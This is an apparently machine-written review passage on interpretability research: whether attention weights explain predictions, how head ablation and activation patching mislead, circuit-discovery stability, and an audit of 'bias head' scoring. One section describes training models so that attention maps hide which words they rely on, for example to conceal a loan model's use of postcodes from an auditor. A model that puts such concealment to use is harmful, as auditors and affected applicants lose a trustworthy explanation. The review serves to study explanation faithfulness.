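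Wiegreffe and Pinter then used each set of weights in a simpler network that sees every word without its context. If the adversary's weights were an equally good account of the text, they should help this network as much as the original weights do. The table gives its F1 scores:

| Weights used | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
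| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were not arbitrary, since they helped a different network on all four tasks. The adversary's weights did worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews, but on the anaemia task they did as well as the original weights.

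This test measures whether attention picks out informative words, not whether the original model used them. An adversary can attend to "was" because its LSTM has carried the evidence from "waste" to that position. Those weights would be useless to a network that reads each word without context, even though the adversary does use that position.

Tutek and Šnajder gave two other reasons why the trained adversary is hard to interpret. It has to copy the original model's mistakes, which pushes it towards the same cues and probably towards similar attention. Also, unless we know which words could justify a prediction, we can't tell whether different weights are a false explanation or a second good one.

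The type of task also matters. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train such adversaries for question answering and natural language inference, but the method did not produce different attention. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) likewise reports that attention weights were essential for explaining models that compare two sequences. Most of the evidence against attention came from binary classification of a single text, where attention may therefore be unusually easy to replace.

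The reply weakened the claim that any prediction has many equally good attention explanations. It did not refute the evidence that attention often ranks words differently from measures of their effect on the prediction.

### Attention that convinces people

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a developer can produce misleading attention on purpose. They chose words known to matter for a task and penalised models during training for attending to them. The models kept most of their accuracy, so they could still use information from those words even though it was hidden in the attention maps. People also found these maps more believable than those from a similar adversarial method.

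The developer of the loan-screening model could use the same method to hide its reliance on the postcode from the auditor.

This is why researchers in the debate distinguished explanations that are faithful to the model from those that are merely plausible to people. Even specialists can easily confuse the two. Tutek and Šnajder first say that a faithful measure must represent the true reasoning behind a decision, but then define faithful attention as attention to the words a human reader would judge relevant, which is a test of plausibility.

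Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, measured both properties in the same models. The models had to identify how one party in a sentence feels about another, or whether one helps or harms the other. People had marked the words that justified each answer, and the researchers trained the attention layer of an LSTM to match these marks. After this training, attention moved from "Medicare" to "hurt" in the sentence "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive".

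To measure faithfulness, they masked each word in turn to find the one whose absence most reduced the model's confidence. They then counted how many words a reader would have to check, from highest attention to lowest, to find that word. On the dataset about help and harm, training reduced this number from about 8 to about 2, so the trained attention was more faithful as well as more plausible.

On the other dataset, which covers opinions in news text, people preferred the trained attention in 34.7% of about 700 comparisons and the untrained attention in 18.0%, with the rest tied. But the trained attention was a poor guide to what mattered to the model, since a reader using it would have had to check about 17 words to find the most important one. Zhong and colleagues suspect the marked phrases were too long and included words the model didn't need.

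They also conclude that this attention was worse than random, but their numbers show only that it was a poor guide to the model's reasons. On average, 69% of the attention fell on words ranked above the most influential one. They take 50% as the chance level, which is right only if attention is spread almost evenly. If one of 20 words gets 81% of the attention and the others get 1% each, an average of 77% of the attention falls on words ranked above a randomly picked one.

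### From one attention layer to many

A single change to the attention weights is harder to interpret in a transformer than in the LSTM classifiers, where all the information had to pass through one weighted average. A transformer has many heads, and the residual stream carries information past each of them. If shuffling one head's weights doesn't change the output, the same information may have reached the output another way.

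An adversary also has to preserve more, because a head in BERT produces 64 numbers instead of one score. Even so, the identifiability result shows that on long texts, alternative weights can leave a head's output exactly the same.

More layers seem to worsen the mixing problem. In a preliminary experiment, Tutek and Šnajder added layers to their LSTM and, after training, replaced its learned attention with equal weights. On long film reviews, F1 fell by 10.0 points with one layer, 3.1 with two and 1.2 with three.

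Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, put the same type of attention layer on top of five encoders, including BERT. They removed words, starting with those that received the most attention, until the model's decision changed. They had to remove 59% of the words with BERT, 56% with an LSTM and 41% with an encoder that processes words separately. Multiplying each word's vector by a learned score that ignores context reduced the figure for BERT to 46%. These results show that a transformer's output vectors mix in information from other words as much as an LSTM's do, but they concern the added layer, not BERT's own attention heads.

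Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, did test attention inside transformers. Their test checks whether an explanation gets the direction of an input's effect right:

1. Find the input $x^*$ with the largest weight in the explanation, ignoring its sign.
2. Remove it and measure how far the model's confidence in its original answer falls: $\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$.
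3. Count a violation if the sign of the weight and the sign of $\Delta C$ disagree.

Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether an input counts for or against a prediction. If removing the most attended input makes the model more confident, that input counted against the prediction. For example, a model that predicts a negative rating for a review that praises the service but calls the food "horrible garbage" may attend strongly to the praise. Someone who reads the attention map as a list of reasons would then mistake the praise for a reason for the negative rating.

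Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three ways of removing an input. The transformers were two models that answer questions about images, and raw attention came from their last attention layer. The other models were mainly LSTMs and convolutional networks with an attention layer:

| Explanation | Violations, other attention models | Violations, transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.5% | 46.8% |
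| Raw attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention times vector length | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Attention rollout | not applicable | 43.4% |
| Attention times gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |

In the transformers, raw attention was barely better than chance at this test. Its rank correlation with the size of the inputs' effects was 0.36, compared with 0.00 for random weights, so it did contain some information about which inputs matter. The evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that attention marks influential inputs than for the claim that it marks the reasons for an answer.

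The columns cover different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't show that transformers are worse. The figures for the other models include many text tasks, while the transformers answered only questions about images. On those questions, raw attention had about 40% violations even in a non-transformer model. Liu and colleagues also found that adding layers to their text classifiers generally increased violations, which is evidence that depth matters, but they did not test a transformer trained on text alone.

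Scores from a model's last layer also don't show whether a particular head matters on a particular input. Replacing one head's attention at a single position badly damaged induction in the four-layer model of code. But making every head's attention uniform barely affected Li and colleagues' bracket classifiers on familiar strings. Both are transformers, so one can't predict from the 2019 findings whether a given attention pattern matters to the output.

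## Removing heads and tracing circuits

What an ablation shows about a head depends partly on what researchers put in place of the head's output.

### What to put in a head's place

Suppose a head helps a model choose between "is" and "are". Along the direction that matters, it writes 5.2 when the subject is singular and 4.8 when it is plural. These numbers are invented. On a sentence with a singular subject, there are four common ways to replace the 5.2:

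| Intervention | New value | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Whether the model needs the head to write anything |
| Mean ablation | 5.0, the average over many sentences | Whether the head's output has to vary with the input |
| Resampling ablation | 5.2 or 4.8, from a random sentence | Whether the output has to fit this input |
| Activation patching | 4.8, from the same sentence with a plural subject | Whether the head carries the information that differs between the two sentences |

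Zero ablation changes the value by 5.2, but the subject's number accounts for very little of that. If later layers rely on the constant part, removing it can do serious damage unrelated to grammar. Kadem and Zheng note that mean ablation reduces the risk of producing activations that never occur in normal use. It doesn't remove the risk, because a head that only ever writes −1 or 1 can have a mean of 0, which it never writes. Resampling gives the head a value it does produce, but that value may never occur together with the other activations.

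Activation patching runs a model three times, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The first run uses the original prompt, the second uses a corrupted prompt, and the third repeats one of these runs with a component's activation replaced by its activation from the other. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the original run to test whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts an original activation into the corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

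The first systematic ablations of heads date from 2019. Kadem and Zheng recount that Michel and colleagues zeroed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed little to performance. The heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the most important. Voita and colleagues instead gave each head a learnable switch and added a training penalty for switches left on. Both studies found that models could lose a majority of their heads without a catastrophic drop in performance. This suggested that models have more heads than they need, but it didn't show that the removed heads had been unused.

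### When removing a head changes nothing

If two heads both write the correct answer and either one is enough, removing one has no effect. Noising would suggest that neither head matters, while denoising would show that each can restore the answer. Some heads, called backup heads, also increase their contribution when another head fails. Bayat Makou and colleagues trace this observation to two studies from 2023. McGrath and colleagues named the compensation the Hydra effect, and Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit.

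Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, gives a clear example of how misleading single ablations can be. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model on children's stories, some of which stated a secret code and later asked for it. Four heads in the first layer attended from the question back to the code. The model's accuracy on the question was 84.3%, and fell as follows when Xu zeroed these heads:

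| Heads removed | Accuracy | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Head 3 | 83.1% | 1.2 |
| Head 6 | 80.7% | 3.6 |
| Head 14 | 77.2% | 7.1 |
| Head 15 | 59.6% | 24.7 |
| All four | 15.1% | 69.2 |

The falls from removing each head separately add up to only 36.6 points, about half the fall from removing all four together. Removing four other heads from the same layer had almost no effect. Someone testing heads one at a time would probably have dismissed head 3.

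Testing every group of heads isn't practical. A model with 144 heads has about 17 million groups of four, so researchers need some way to choose which to test. Attention patterns are useful for making that choice, even when they can't establish a head's function.

### When removing a head has a misleading effect

A change in the output doesn't show that researchers have found the right mechanism. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind activation patching: that the chosen components include all the causal pathways, that patching doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and that the measured behaviour reflects the property of interest. None of the ten interpretability papers they examined had a section devoted to such assumptions.

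A 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues showed how the second assumption can fail. According to Lin and Liu, patching a direction that seemed to represent a known feature changed the model's behaviour as expected. But activating a perpendicular direction in the same subspace had the same effect, so the experiment didn't show that the feature's direction caused the change.

A small invented example shows how patching part of a vector can create an effect. Suppose a head writes (1, 0) when the correct name is Mary and (−1, 0) when it is John. No later layer uses the first number. Later layers would respond to the second number, but it is always 0. Copying the whole vector from the Mary prompt into the John prompt has no effect. Now let $x = (-1, 0)$ and $x' = (1, 0)$, and patch only the part of the vector along the diagonal $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$:

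$$x + \big((x'-x)\cdot v\big)\,v = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1)$$

The second number is now 1, a value the model never produces, and the output changes. A researcher could easily conclude that the diagonal direction determines which name the model uses. Patching the whole vector as well would expose the mistake.

A single random set of heads can be a poor control for a removal experiment. Xu tested whether Pythia-1B could continue a repeated pair in a sequence of random tokens, and it did so correctly 4.05% of the time. Removing one random set of heads raised accuracy to 36.05%. Removing eight other random sets from the same layers gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.30%, with an average of 8.02%. A researcher who used only one set could therefore conclude either that these layers suppress induction or that almost any of their heads are essential to it, depending on the set drawn.

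Most of Xu's comparisons use a single random set of heads as a control. In Pythia-1B, removing three heads with strong induction patterns reduced accuracy to 0.25%, while removing a random set left it at 4.40%. In OLMoE, which has 1 billion active parameters, removing the four induction heads reduced accuracy from 4.80% to zero, but removing a random set also reduced it to 1.30%. OLMo 1B's baseline accuracy was 1%, or 20 correct answers out of 2,000. The induction heads probably matter in all three models, since the same result recurs and fits their attention patterns, but these controls don't measure precisely how much more they matter than other heads.

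The choice of layers for the control also matters. Xu trained six copies of the story model from different seeds and looked in each for the heads that retrieved the code. In a second copy, the candidates were four heads in the last two layers. Removing them lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%, but removing the four first-layer heads identified in the first copy lowered it to 25.1%. Xu concludes that both copies use the same first-layer heads.

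Training does not tie a head's function to its number, so if four of the 16 first-layer heads in the second copy retrieve the code, the chance that they have the same numbers as in the first copy is 1 in 1,820. A simpler explanation is that removing almost any four first-layer heads harms the second copy. A control using random first-layer heads would test this, but the random control for that copy came only from the last two layers.

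Interventions can also correct a head's label. Xu classified one head in Pythia-410M as a first-token head because it attended most to the first token, and a reader would probably have taken it for an attention sink. But removing this head alone cut the model's induction accuracy in half. The head also attended strongly to the token that induction should copy, which the label missed because it was based only on the head's strongest pattern.

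### One computation, many circuits

Researchers often want to find a whole circuit, not just test a few heads. ACDC, an automated method, treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Each edge carries the output of one node to the input of a later one. The method replaces the signal on one edge at a time with the signal from a corrupted prompt, and permanently drops the edge $e$ if

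$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{full}} \,\Vert\, p_{C\setminus\{e\}}\big) < \tau$$

Here $C$ is the set of edges not yet removed, KL divergence measures how far the reduced model's predictions are from the full model's, and $\tau$ is a threshold. The edges left at the end form the circuit.

Redundancy affects this search too. If two routes carry the same information, ACDC can drop the first one it tests because the second still works, but it must then keep the second. A slightly different set of prompts could reverse the choice, and the two circuits would look like different mechanisms.

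Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether such differences are meaningful. The models had to copy from an earlier sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the next word should be D. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how common they were in the training data and matched the bands for word length. The copying rule was the same in every band. A fifth condition mixed the bands in proportion to word frequency. The researchers ran ACDC three times per condition, with newly drawn words each time, on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

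The circuits passed the usual checks. In models with at least 160 million parameters, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own condition. Removing a circuit's edges left accuracy below 0.5% in all 75 cases, and every circuit did better than 100 random sets of edges of the same size.

They also looked specialised. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were consistently larger. Circuits from the same band also overlapped more than circuits from different bands. The overlap here is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges two circuits share by the number of distinct edges in both:

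| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

The difference between the two overlap columns is statistically reliable but small. Two circuits of equal size share about 56% of their edges at an overlap of 0.385, and about 54% at 0.366. In the largest model, repeating the analysis with new words from the same band therefore changes nearly half the circuit, and switching to another band changes only about two percentage points more.

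The last two columns show how the apparently specialised edges affect accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges found in all five conditions, which they call the universal core, and added the edges found in only one condition. Edges found only with rare words improved accuracy on common words almost as much as on rare ones. In the largest model, the gain on other bands was 97% of the gain on the band where ACDC found the edges. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

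Only 1% to 2% of these band-specific edges appeared in all three runs for their own band, compared with 57% to 82% of edges in the universal core. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization because the circuits look specialized, but their functions don't differ in the same way.

The core alone recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. But edges present in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. ACDC can select different routes each time, so requiring an edge to appear in every analysis would discard many useful edges.

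Familiar attention patterns were a fairly good guide to which heads belonged to the stable core. Previous-token heads were much more common in the core than elsewhere, and in the largest model the core included all 25 heads that attended from the final position to the answer. Heads that attended mainly to the first token were rarer in the core and accounted for many of the unstable edges.

### How strong is the case for interchangeable circuits?

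The best evidence that the method can detect real specialisation comes from a task with two known routes. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token. One rule required copying from the prompt, and the other required recalling a memorised answer. In six models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall depended on feed-forward blocks. ACDC was then run through the same analysis, and this time the circuits' functions did differ:

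| | Two runs, same rule | Two different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Accuracy when moved to the other run or rule | about 100% of the original | 58%, where guessing gives 50% |

This shows that the analysis doesn't find every pair of circuits interchangeable. But the two routes were extremely different, so the control provides little evidence about whether the analysis would detect a subtle difference in a language model.

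The copying circuits that ACDC extracted were also not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rarer words. This is probably because the circuits for common words are smaller and lack some generally useful edges. Adding edges from any one band helps with all of them, which fits this explanation.

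A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on a circuit's own band remained in all five models, which may reflect some slight specialisation. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to resampling, because it disappeared with zero ablation and was not statistically significant with mean ablation. But with zero ablation, the band-specific edges clearly improved accuracy in only one of the five models, so the others had no useful gain to compare. With mean ablation, the advantage in the three largest models was larger, at about 5 to 7 points, although too variable to be statistically significant.

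Another of their tests replaced the whole residual stream vector at the final position with the vector from a prompt in a different band. The output followed the new vector at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. But the best results came from replacing the vector late in the network, where it may already contain the answer. If it does, the output would follow the vector regardless of which heads had produced the answer. The test is good evidence that the bands store answers in a similar form, but not that they compute them in the same way.

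A second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, gave broadly similar results. The circuits differed between bands, but their edges transferred well, and the edges found in most conditions recovered nearly all of the accuracy. Circuits for rare words were not larger in this task, so that pattern may be specific to copying. In Pythia-410M, circuits still scored 1.9 points higher on their own band, a statistically significant difference.

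This evidence covers only one family of models, two simple tasks and one kind of variation in the input. ACDC also kept or dropped each edge at every token position at once, so it could miss cases where bands used the same edge at different positions. Word frequency did clearly affect processing in one way, as the model settled on rare words in later layers than it did on common ones. The study therefore supports only the limited conclusion that different circuit diagrams aren't enough to show different mechanisms.

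### Scores that make a circuit look complete

How researchers evaluate a circuit can hide these differences. Suppose a circuit includes the edge from head A to head B, but not the edge from A to head C. An edge-level evaluation keeps only A's signal to B, while a source-level evaluation keeps everything A sends, including its signal to C, because A is part of the circuit.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that source-level evaluation raised the accuracy of the universal core, not of the complete circuits, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest. In the largest model, the core did little by itself but looked nearly complete once its heads regained all their outgoing connections.

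A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on what replaces the missing signals. Circuits from the larger models kept most of their accuracy with resampling, but when zeros replaced the missing signals, accuracy in models with 410 million parameters or more fell almost to chance. A circuit's score is hard to interpret without knowing both what the evaluation kept and what replaced the rest.

### Consistent circuits that aren't specific

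A circuit can recur reliably and still be little help in understanding the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, including addition, name completion and science questions, in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of attention heads and feed-forward blocks with the largest estimated effect. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of the examples.

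EAP-IG estimates effects using gradients along a path between the original and corrupted inputs, while RelP replaces the gradient with a signal that traces the output's relevance back through the layers. With EAP-IG, the task's circuit contained a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit. But on average, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points.

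Individual neurons gave the opposite result. With EAP-IG, only 3.9% of an example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit, but removing the task's circuit damaged that task 29.4 points more than removing another task's circuit did. Whether researchers get a stable circuit or a specific one therefore depends on the size of the parts they choose. A preliminary test with learned features in Gemma 2 2B gave results similar to those for neurons.

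Much of the overlap between component circuits came from feed-forward blocks. In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components: 14 feed-forward blocks and three heads, one of which was an attention sink. Ablating these components would probably harm almost any task, but that wouldn't explain how the model adds numbers.

The size of the circuits exaggerates this overlap in Gemma. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, including 26 feed-forward blocks, so the top 10% is 23 components. In the two Gemma models, feed-forward blocks made up more than 93% of the EAP-IG circuits. Any two sets of 23 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 20, whatever the tasks are. Smaller circuits, or separate rankings of heads and feed-forward blocks, would better test whether the tasks use different heads.

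Addition is an exception to the general lack of specificity. When Li and Subramani removed only the components that addition didn't share with another task, accuracy on addition fell by 95%, compared with 25% on other tasks. Circuit discovery can therefore find task-specific components, but confirming that they are specific requires testing them on other tasks.

The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. Circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. If one researcher used EAP-IG and another used RelP on the same model, they could conclude from simply comparing their diagrams that the model had two quite different mechanisms for one task.

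### The same heads carrying different information

Circuits can also differ in ways that a list of heads doesn't show. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, starts with a head that attends strongly from one position to another and looks for the reason:

1. It splits the vectors at both positions into the outputs of earlier components.
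2. It uses singular value decomposition to split the head's QK matrix into pairs of directions. Each output along one of these directions is a candidate signal.
3. It ranks the signals by their effect on the attention weight, then removes them in order until the weight falls below a threshold.
4. It repeats the process for heads that wrote the removed signals, working back through the model.

Franco and colleagues applied this to name-completion prompts in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The circuits fell into distinct groups, which depended strongly on the order of the names in GPT-2 and on smaller changes in wording in Pythia. Across groups, heads received different signals and so identified the correct name in different ways. With prompts in several languages, the models reused many of the same components, but the signals were often specific to a language.

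Franco and colleagues found the same heads responding to different information. This is almost the reverse of phantom specialization, in which Bayat Makou and colleagues found different edges that did the same job. Researchers who count shared components can therefore miss a real difference as easily as they can infer one that doesn't exist.

The evidence for different mechanisms is incomplete. ACC++ finds what causes an attention weight, which may not be what causes the model's answer. Franco and colleagues partly addressed this by ablating some signals, which often affected performance while barely changing the residual stream. But Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco's group did not test whether a circuit from one type of prompt also works on another. Such a test would show how much the differences matter to the answer.

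Some of the signals also aren't easy to describe. Franco and colleagues had a language model write a short description of each one, then tested whether the description fitted examples with a strong signal better than random examples. The descriptions passed this test for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. A description that passes captures something about the signal but may miss some of what the head uses.

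### A baseline for comparing models

Before comparing circuits from two models, researchers need to know how much circuits extracted from the same model differ. They can measure this by running the same extraction method several times on each model, with fresh prompts each time. If circuits from one model overlap with each other by only 0.4, an overlap of 0.4 between circuits from two models is no evidence that the models' mechanisms differ.

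Tigges and colleagues found that circuit membership can change late in training, but some of that change may come from the search for circuits. Extracting several circuits from one checkpoint would show how much. Researchers could also run a circuit from an earlier checkpoint on a later one to see whether its edges still work.

To compare circuits across separately trained models, researchers first have to match the heads, and matching errors will make the circuits look more different than they are. A good control would be to run the whole procedure on two copies of one model, with the heads in one copy renumbered at random. Both copies have the same mechanism, so any difference between their circuits would come from the search or the matching.

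## Audits of scores that give heads a name

Many papers name heads without tracing a circuit. Researchers choose a concept such as bias or retrieval, score every head for it, and name the few highest-scoring heads after it. They then usually ablate those heads and check whether the related behaviour changes. Some scores use a head's attention pattern, while others use the vector the head writes, which avoids some problems with attention weights. Either kind of score can still measure something that merely correlates with the concept in the researchers' data. An audit checks for this by testing rival explanations for the score, and by comparing the effect of ablating the named heads with the effect of ablating others.

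### How a method finds "bias heads"

Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, audited a method called DiffHeads. Its inventors, Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, asked language models to choose between two groups, for example whether men or women are more trustworthy. The models gave far more biased answers when told to answer directly than when told to think step by step. Han and colleagues suspected that a few heads produce the biased answers and lie mostly dormant during step-by-step reasoning. They look for these heads as follows:

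1. They collect answers to the same questions under both instructions, and a second language model labels each answer fair or unfair.
2. They score every head on each set of answers:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \max(0,\; o_t \cdot u)^2$$

3. They standardise the scores within each layer and select the heads that rank in the top $k$ for unfair answers but not for fair ones.
4. They set the output of these heads to zero while the model answers.

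In the formula, $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $o_t$ is the vector that the head writes at token $t$, and $u$ is a reference vector, an average that represents the answer. Negative dot products count as zero. If a head's output has dot products of 2, −1 and 1 with $u$ at three tokens, its score is (2² + 0 + 1²)/3, or about 1.67. The score measures how strongly a head writes in the direction of the answer. The formula doesn't refer to gender, race or any other group, so only the fair and unfair labels connect the score with bias.

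On 2,516 questions, the method reduced the share of unfair direct answers from 57.9% to 28.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 31.7% to 10.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. Masking random heads instead gave 68.1% and 27.7%. These results are the best argument for the method, but they only show the effect of masking the heads. The score could still measure something other than bias.

One of Han and colleagues' experiments also fits their theory poorly. In a pilot on Qwen, they picked heads in the final layer by attention scores and masked them. Unfairness changed by up to 18 points with direct answers and by up to 60 points with step-by-step reasoning, even though the heads should be dormant during step-by-step reasoning. They also describe both changes as increases, but removing bias heads should reduce unfairness.

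### Response length as a rival explanation

Alam repeated the method on the same two models, using 60 questions under each instruction and a persona that encouraged biased answers. Both models gave unfair answers less often when told to reason first than when told to answer directly. The rate fell from 80.0% to 22.5% for Qwen and from 77.8% to 16.7% for Llama.

The map of bias heads records how much higher each head scores on unfair answers than on fair ones. Alam then made a second map by ignoring those labels and comparing long answers with short ones. Across all heads, the two maps correlated at −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama, so the "bias heads" were largely the heads that score low on long answers. Unfair answers tend to be shorter because naming a group takes fewer words than declining to choose. Four further checks supported this conclusion, including one in which the correlation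 remained strong when the comparison used only direct answers.

All this evidence was correlational, and nearly all the unfair answers in the data were short. Alam therefore added two instructions that produced the missing combinations. One told the model to choose and then explain in detail, and the other told it to answer in one short sentence. The ten selected heads stayed the same. The table gives the correlation of their score with length and with the unfair label under each instruction:

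| Instruction | Labelled answers | Correlation with length | Correlation with unfair label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 60 | −0.679 | 0.780 |
| Think step by step | 40 | 0.224 | 0.615 |
| Explain in detail | 60 | −0.277 | 0.387 |
| One short sentence | 60 | −0.025 | 0.725 |

Across all 220 answers, the score still correlated with length at −0.758, mainly because the four instructions produced answers with different lengths and average scores. Within a single instruction, the correlation with length was negative, close to zero or positive, depending on the instruction, but the correlation with the label was always positive.

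Alam considers the short-sentence condition decisive, because length explained only 1% of the variance in the score there. That figure is low partly because the answers, which averaged ten tokens, varied little in length. The better evidence is that the score still followed the label when length hardly varied, which it couldn't have done if it measured only length. Length may still somewhat influence the score over a wider range of lengths, as the direct answers suggest.

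### Bias, or the mention of a group?

Ruling out length as the explanation for the score doesn't show that the score measures bias. The instruction alone explained 64% of the variance in the score, compared with 52% for length and label together. The four instructions differ in wording, position and answer format, so the experiment can't show which difference affects the score.

The label is also hard to separate from whether an answer names a group. In the short-sentence condition, the two matched in 59 of 60 answers. Under Alam's labelling rule, an answer counts as unfair only if it names a group, and short refusals such as "not determined by gender" usually name none. Length and whether the answer named a group together explained 53% of the variance in the score, while length and the label explained 55%. A head that writes group names would therefore look almost the same as a head that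 produces bias.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, illustrate this problem with an imaginary dataset in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that responds to the male doctors could represent either property, and only examples where the two differ can show which.

Fair answers that mention a group should be easier to find among longer answers, such as the refusal "Rich people are not inherently more intelligent than poor people." Alam states in the abstract that label, length and group mention are inseparable within any fixed prompt, but the audit measured the overlap between label and group mention only for short answers, where length clearly differed from both. The evidence therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that this way of collecting and labelling answers did not separate bias from the mention of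 a group. Alam suggests comparing the probabilities a model gives to a fixed set of answers, or using the same prompt for the fair and unfair examples.

The method is also circular in two ways. It uses the same kind of label to select heads and to measure whether removing them helped, so it could succeed by changing the form of the answers. It also compares each head with a reference vector taken from the answer, which that head helped to produce.

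### Ablation against matched random heads

Alam then ablated the selected heads on 80 new questions. Han and colleagues don't specify which layer the reference vector comes from, so the audit tried both the final layer and each head's own layer. The choice mattered a great deal, since on Qwen the two versions shared only two of their ten heads. The unfairness rate below leaves out answers that the labelling rule couldn't classify:

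| Model | Layer of reference vector | Unfair, intact model | Unfair, heads ablated | Unclassifiable answers, heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Final | 76.2% | 77.5% | 0 |
| Qwen | Head's own | 76.2% | 87.3% | 1 |
| Llama | Head's own | 70.8% | 79.5% | 7 |
| Llama | Final | 70.8% | 58.2% | 25 |

In the first three cases, unfairness stayed about the same or rose. In the fourth, it fell, but nearly a third of the output was unusable, so Alam excluded that result. Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. In a separate test on Qwen without ablation, dropping the persona reduced unfairness from 96.7% to 18.0%.

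For comparison, Alam drew ten random sets for each model, replacing every selected head with another from the same layer. This matters because ablating heads at different depths can do different amounts of damage. After excluding sets that broke more than 20% of the answers, unfairness ranged from 64.1% to 100% in Qwen and from 60.3% to 88.6% in Llama. The matched selections, in the first and third rows of the table, fell well inside these ranges. A researcher who drew only one random set could have concluded either that removing arbitrary heads makes Qwen fairer or that it makes Qwen always unfair. Xu's random sets for Pythia-1B varied enough to mislead in the same way.

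Other recent studies differ in how closely their random heads match the chosen heads in depth. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) subtracts the score after ablating the chosen heads from the average score after ablating three random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. This removes the effect of depth, although three sets give only a rough estimate of the spread. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) uses five random orderings that match the number of heads but not their layers. In *Inherited Heads* (2026), the researchers considered reporting that a published head score performed worse than random, but decided against it because their random heads came from different depths.

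### A positive control on refusals

Finding no effect is informative only if the experiment could have detected one. Alam tested whether it could by ablating the reverse set, which contains the heads that rank high for fair answers but not for unfair ones. Fair answers here are mostly refusals to choose, so one might expect removing these heads to reduce refusals. Removing them changed 8 of Qwen's answers and 13 of Llama's from fair to unfair, and none from unfair to fair. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a result this one-sided in the two models would be very unlikely ($p = 2.7 \times 10^{-5}$).

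The experiment can therefore detect a loss of refusals, but the comparison is with the intact model, so it doesn't show that the score identifies refusal heads better than chance. On Llama, the reverse set raised unfairness more than any random set did. On Qwen, its effect was well within the range of the random sets, and one random set eliminated all 19 refusals. With the other reference vector, Qwen's "bias heads" and "refusal heads" reduced refusals by about the same amount, so the score barely distinguished them.

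The random sets also provide a control that Alam doesn't emphasise. Two of them produced a statistically significant increase in Qwen's refusals, from 19 to 27. The experiment could therefore also detect a fall in unfairness, which the selected heads did not produce.

### When broken answers look fair

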